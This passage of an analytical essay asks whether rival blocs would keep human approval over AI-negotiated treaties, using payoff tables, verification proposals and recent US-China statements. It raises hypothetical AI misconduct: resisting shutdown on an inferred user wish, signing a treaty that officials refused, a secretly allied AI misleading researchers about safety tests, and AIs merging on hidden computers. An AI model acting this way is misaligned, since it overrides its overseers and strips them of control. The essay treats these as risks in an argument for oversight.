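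Under that explanation, an AI might resist being switched off if it concludes that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Similarly, the ratifying bloc's AI might sign a treaty that officials had just refused, because it thought they would come to like it. It might be right about the treaty, but the officials would have no way to stop it when it was wrong. Christiano accepted that people may want to make AIs obey in all cases as a safeguard, even where they wouldn't choose obedience on reflection.

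Another suggestion from the exchange is that people could judge a plan they don't understand by questioning other AIs about it, much as a minister relies on engineers to judge a bridge. This would help officials accept a brilliant treaty that they couldn't have understood alone. But the advising AIs may share the negotiator's faults or goals. In the later scenario by the AI Futures Project, Chinese researchers ask Deep-1 to help them interpret safety tests of Agent-4. Deep-1 is secretly Agent-4's ally and steers them towards doubting the results.

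An AI that can't consult anyone has weaknesses of its own. One commenter imagined an AI that borrows its rivals' beliefs on questions it can't put to its human. A rival could pick an uncheckable claim which, if true, would make it likely to win a future war. The rival would start to believe the claim, wait for the other AI to copy it, and then offer a very one-sided peace deal. Christiano said he wasn't imagining an AI that literally copies its rivals. Still, an official who asked why the terms were so bad might notice this sort of trick.

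Christiano's reply to Dai is strongest for deals that leave the bloc free to choose later. The bloc's AI could buy computer chips or lease a port under a mandate, because officials can decide afterwards how to use them. But a value handshake commits the bloc's resources to a fixed compromise, so officials who disagree with it a year later have no influence left to redirect.

The bloc could therefore let its AI gather resources freely and reserve human approval for agreements that settle what those resources are for. This would remove most of the delay and still protect the bloc where mistakes would do the most harm. But it wouldn't fully answer Dai, because officials could still wrongly reject a good merger, and the rival might not offer it again.

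## Whether rivals could jointly keep human approval

A bloc whose leaders think human approval is worth a 30-day wait might still drop the approval requirement if they expect their rivals to do so. How reasonable that is depends on the number of parties and on what a party gains by giving its AI full authority to sign.

### Two parties and three

If only one of two parties lets its AI sign without human approval, it gains very little, because the treaty still has to wait for the other side's approval. It takes on the risk that its AI will sign something bad without saving any time.

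Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty is worth 10 to each bloc if officials on both sides review it, and that a bloc loses 1 on average by trusting its AI instead. A bloc that delegates alone gets 9, and the other still gets 10. If both delegate, they save the 30 days. If the treaty loses 0.1% of its value a day, that adds about 0.3 for each bloc. Each then gets about 9.3, so they have no reason to delegate even together. If their AIs were so good that each bloc lost only 0.1 by trusting them, both would get about 10.2 and would be right to drop approval. They would be doing so because both benefited, without competition forcing either of them.

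A third bloc changes this, because two fast blocs can settle with each other while the slow one waits for human approval. The next table gives invented payoffs for three blocs, leaving out the small gain from finishing sooner.

| Blocs that delegate | Each bloc that delegates gets | Each bloc that keeps approval gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 |
| One | 9 | 10 |
| Two | 12 | 5 |
| All three | 9 | – |

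A bloc that delegates alone again loses 1 through its AI's mistakes and gains nothing. If two blocs delegate, each still loses 1 this way but gains 3, because the two share out the best terms before the third can respond. If all three delegate, each loses 1 and gains nothing, because there is no bloc left to exclude.

So no bloc gains by delegating alone, but any two gain by delegating together. The third then follows, because 9 is better than 5, and all three end up worse off than when they started. No bloc can then go back alone without dropping from 9 to 5.

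A bloc may delegate because it suspects the others will, even if it hasn't seen any of them do it. Suppose it thinks that each of the other two will delegate with probability *q*, independently of the other. It can expect 10 − 5*q*² if it keeps approval and 9 + 6*q* − 6*q*² if it delegates. Delegating is better once *q* passes about 17%, so a fairly mild suspicion is enough. The blocs could bring about the outcome they fear, like the customers in Jedlička's bank run.

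On the other hand, two blocs that think ahead may not want to start delegating. If the payoffs in the table are yearly, each of the two gains 2 per year while the third bloc holds out, then loses 1 per year after it follows. Over nine years, they gain overall only if the third bloc takes more than three years to follow. Delegating would therefore tempt them if the third bloc had to amend its constitution first, but not if it could follow within a week. The prospect of later losses wouldn't deter them if they could win a single deal and keep it for good, such as the passage through the strait.

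### When delegating pays whatever the others do

In the table, a bloc whose rivals both keep human approval does better by keeping it too. This is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each bloc would delegate whatever the others did.

The payoffs would turn into a prisoner's dilemma if speed also brought gains outside the negotiation. Suppose full authority lets a bloc's AI buy scarce computer chips the moment they come on sale. Each bloc that delegates gains 2 from this and makes each of the other two lose 1.

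| Blocs that delegate | Each bloc that delegates gets | Each bloc that keeps approval gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 |
| One | 11 | 9 |
| Two | 13 | 3 |
| All three | 9 | – |

A bloc now does better by delegating, whatever its rivals do. It gets 11 instead of 10 if neither rival delegates, 13 instead of 9 if one does, and 9 instead of 3 if both do. Yet all three would still prefer the 10 they each had at the start to the 9 they each get when all of them delegate.

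A bloc gains by delegating alone only if the outside gain is larger than what it loses through its AI's mistakes. Better AI reduces those losses, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. It also leaves the blocs less badly off if they all delegate.

Share trading fits this second table fairly well, since a firm that let computers trade for it gained an advantage whether or not its rivals did the same. Treaties fit it less well, because a bloc can let its AI buy chips under a mandate and still send treaties to its officials. Once every bloc does that, the outside gain no longer depends on who has dropped ratification, and the first table applies again. A prisoner's dilemma is the better model where a bloc can't separate treaties from the other work it gives its AI. For example, an AI that commands a bloc's forces might have to promise help to an ally within seconds.

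What the blocs need from each other depends on which model is right. In the first table, a bloc that can see its rivals still approving their treaties has no reason to delegate alone, so the blocs mostly need to reassure each other and stop any two of them from pairing up. In the second, a bloc gains by delegating even if it knows both rivals will keep approval, so reassurance isn't enough and the blocs would have to penalize delegation.

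### Proof that a person approved

Blocs could deter delegation by refusing to deal with any AI that can't prove a human approved the agreement. A lone delegator would then have no partners. But two delegators could still deal with each other, so the third bloc would have to refuse both. In the first table, each member of the pair gains 2 compared with keeping approval, so the refusal deters them if losing the third bloc's business would reduce each one's payoff by more than 2.

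By refusing, the third bloc would also lose the 5 it could still get from the pair, when it could have 9 by joining them, so the pair might expect it to give in. The threat is more believable if the bloc has already passed a law against such deals, for the reason Schelling gave about Congress. Twenty blocs contain 190 possible pairs, compared with three among three blocs, so some pair is more likely to be tempted, but it would risk losing 18 partners instead of one.

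The refusal also needs a way to check for human approval. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a proposal from November 2026, describes one for companies and government departments. The organisation registers each AI agent to a legal person and writes the limits on the agent's authority into a contract that software can apply. Before the agent acts, the software allows the act, refuses it, or sends it to a named person for approval. If that person approves, the software carries out exactly the act they saw. The other side's own software can check the approval and turn away agents that lack valid credentials.

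When an official approves an AI's request in a workplace chat, the other side can't be sure the official had the authority to do so, and people can later edit or delete the message. The proposed system keeps a record that both sides can rely on. For important acts, it can require several people to approve separately, each contributing one part of the credential. If a principal withdraws its AI's authority, the other side's software quickly detects the change. That would make it hard for the other side to claim later that it had reasonably relied on the AI's ostensible authority.

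However, the other side learns only that somebody used the right credential. An official who approves every treaty unread leaves much the same record as one who studies each for 30 days, and a lazy minister could let the AI use the credential. The proposed system offers some protection against tired approvers. It attaches a name to every approval, and if one person receives too many requests, it narrows what the AI may do or calls for a second approver. But *Law at the Speed of AI* treats the quality of the person's judgement as outside the system and lists empirical validation among its open questions.

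The proposal also relies on a referee that both parties accept. Two companies in one country could use a registry whose operators answer to a court. Rival blocs would probably each run their own registry, and a bloc that wanted to cheat could give its AI a false credential.

Blocs might learn more from older methods. A minister could answer questions about the text from the other side's diplomats, without an AI's help, and then sign it in front of them. A parliament could debate the treaty in public. Occasional refusals are also good evidence that officials are deciding for themselves, but a lack of refusals doesn't show that they aren't, because their AI may be good at predicting what they will accept.

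Proving that nobody read a treaty is much easier than proving that somebody did. If a bloc signs 400 pages an hour after the AIs finish them, no human has reviewed them properly. In the first table, a bloc gains from delegating only by settling quickly with another fast bloc, so at least its partner would know it had delegated. Outsiders would find out too, unless the pair kept the treaty secret.

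### One waiting period for everyone

The blocs could instead adopt a common approval window, so that no agreement binds anyone until 30 days after the parties publish it. A bloc could still let its AI sign on the first day, but the signature would not take effect before its rivals' officials had time to decide. In the first table, two delegators would then get 9 each instead of 12, and the third bloc would keep its 10. Each bloc would do best by keeping human approval whatever the others did, and being able to prove that a human had read the text would matter much less.

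In the second table, the window would have to cover purchases of chips as well, or a bloc would still gain by delegating.

Economists have proposed a much faster version of this for stock exchanges. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the race for speed is a symptom of flawed market design. Budish (2016) explains in a set of slides that someone is always first as long as exchanges process orders one at a time. The three economists propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then trades them together at a single price.

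In the earlier example, a trader was offering a share for £10.00 when news made it worth £10.02, and whoever reacted first made the profit. In a batch auction, the trader usually has time to cancel the offer before the batch closes. If the offer is still there, several buyers will want it, and they have to compete on price instead of speed, which pushes the price close to £10.02. Being 10 microseconds faster helps only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the batch, which is one ten-thousandth of the time.

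The state that controls the strait could likewise collect offers for 30 days and then choose the best. The ratifying bloc's officials would use that time to decide whether to approve their AI's offer of 100. If they approved it, it would be as firm as the fast bloc's 90 by the deadline, and they would win without paying a deposit.

In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim also argue that batching would make markets less prone to small, sudden crashes. They point out that continuous trading is implicitly designed for infinitely fast computers, while batching allows for the limits of real ones. A common approval window would likewise allow for the limits of officials, if it was long enough for the slowest bloc. If one bloc needed six months, the others might reasonably refuse to wait. The blocs would also want an exception for emergencies such as ceasefires, which shouldn't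 have to wait 30 days, but two blocs in a hurry would be inclined to call their deal an emergency.

Batching is harder to enforce between blocs than on an exchange. An exchange can impose it because every order passes through its computers, but two blocs can negotiate wherever they like. They could settle privately in an hour and start acting on the terms while everyone else waited for day 30. The window would still make such a deal riskier, because neither side could hold the other to it. But if the blocs' AIs can read each other's programs and trust what they read, the blocs may not need the treaty to be in force before relying on it.

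The United Nations Charter gives states a little leverage to keep human approval. It requires member states to register their treaties, and a party to an unregistered treaty can't invoke it before any UN body. States could add a 30-day wait to that rule, but it would have little effect on two blocs that never intended to go to court.

Even among exchanges, which could enforce batching, most large ones still process orders continuously, and Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batch matching to continuous trading in 2020. Exchanges earn money by selling fast connections to traders who compete on speed, so many have little reason to end that competition. The blocs with the fastest AIs would probably also have little reason to accept a common approval window.

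### What rivals have agreed on so far

The United States and China have already agreed to keep one kind of decision under human control. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). The one-sentence commitment in the readout includes no way for either country to check the other's compliance.

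When Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a possible area for cooperation, but the two sides didn't discuss it in depth or hold follow-up talks in the months afterwards, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. Chatham House, a British institute, argued in *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) that the 2024 statement had at least shown that major powers could agree on this subject. It suggested that Trump and Xi reaffirm the commitment and perhaps go further.

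In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

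Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He argued that the agreement had nothing to do with the countries' competition, which would continue (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he is right, rivals can compete to build better AI and still agree to limit what it decides.

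The agreement is hard to assess because so little of it is public. Bessent spoke first of "any" military decision and then only of "major" operations, which could leave out a great deal. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. The two presidents also issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day. It promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but doesn't mention AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

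Nuclear weapons are also an unusually easy case. The United States had already said in 2022 that it would keep a human involved in decisions to use them, so it gave up nothing by repeating this alongside China. Both countries have missile submarines that are meant to survive a surprise attack, so a person can take a few extra minutes to decide without losing the ability to retaliate. A country in that position would keep human control even if its rival didn't, because it gains little by delegating the decision to an AI, whose mistake could kill millions of people.

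Ordinary military operations are closer to the second table, because a side whose AI can fire at incoming drones without human approval has an advantage whatever the other side does. If the Shenzhen agreement holds in those operations, it will be much better evidence that rivals can jointly give up speed. Neither statement covers an AI that signs a treaty.

### Agreeing before anyone can delegate

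A rule on treaties would be easier to negotiate before the blocs know which of them will be fast. In the first table, when two blocs delegate and one doesn't, the three get an average of about 9.7. A bloc that is equally likely to end up in any of those positions would prefer a rule that guarantees it 10. Once two blocs know they will be the fast pair, they can expect 12 each, at least for a while, and may lose interest in the rule.

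One existing proposal is for rival states to reach a wider agreement before either deploys advanced AI. In its starting scenario, one state is more than 75% confident that a rival will be able to deploy such a system within two years. The state could accept this, but the rival would then choose the system's goals and safety precautions alone. The state could instead threaten sanctions, sabotage or air strikes, but that might lead to a war that neither side intended. Negotiating may therefore be the least bad choice.

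The agreement would forbid deployment until the developer could prove that the system was aligned, and would settle what the state may use the system for. The proposal's term for these talks is a "short reflection", because they would settle early some questions that people might otherwise spend generations on. A clause barring AIs from signing treaties without human approval would fit easily into such an agreement, and would probably be less controversial than a list of permitted goals.

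The hard part is giving each side enough reason to believe the other is complying. Inspectors could visit data centres and interview researchers, and each state could warn the other before a large training run. States have already accepted intrusive inspections under treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The proposal also draws on permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. Each state could give the other the power to block certain uses of its computers, so that neither could start them alone.

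A lock like this would suit a value handshake well. Officials in each bloc would hold a key, and the merged system couldn't start until both blocs had used theirs. Inspectors from the other side could test the lock in advance, which is far easier than testing whether a minister has understood a treaty. The blocs would need it only for agreements they couldn't reverse, so it wouldn't delay ordinary deals. But it would control only the computers the inspectors knew about, and two AIs trying to merge without permission would use others.

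States have often misjudged each other's weapons programmes. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, sooner than the United States expected, and in the late 1950s American officials greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. An AI project might be easier to hide than a weapons programme, because it can run in data centres that also do ordinary work. A bloc that suspects a hidden project could easily conclude that a rival is more than 17% likely to delegate.

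Companies such as Walmart already let AI make binding deals, so for many supply contracts it is too late for rivals to agree in advance to keep human approval. Governments still have time, as none has announced that an AI may sign treaties for it. A promise to keep human approval of treaties would be easy to make, as the nuclear promise was, because governments would not have to change anything they do now. But the blocs would find out whether the promise would hold only when one of them had an AI good enough to make breaking it worthwhile.
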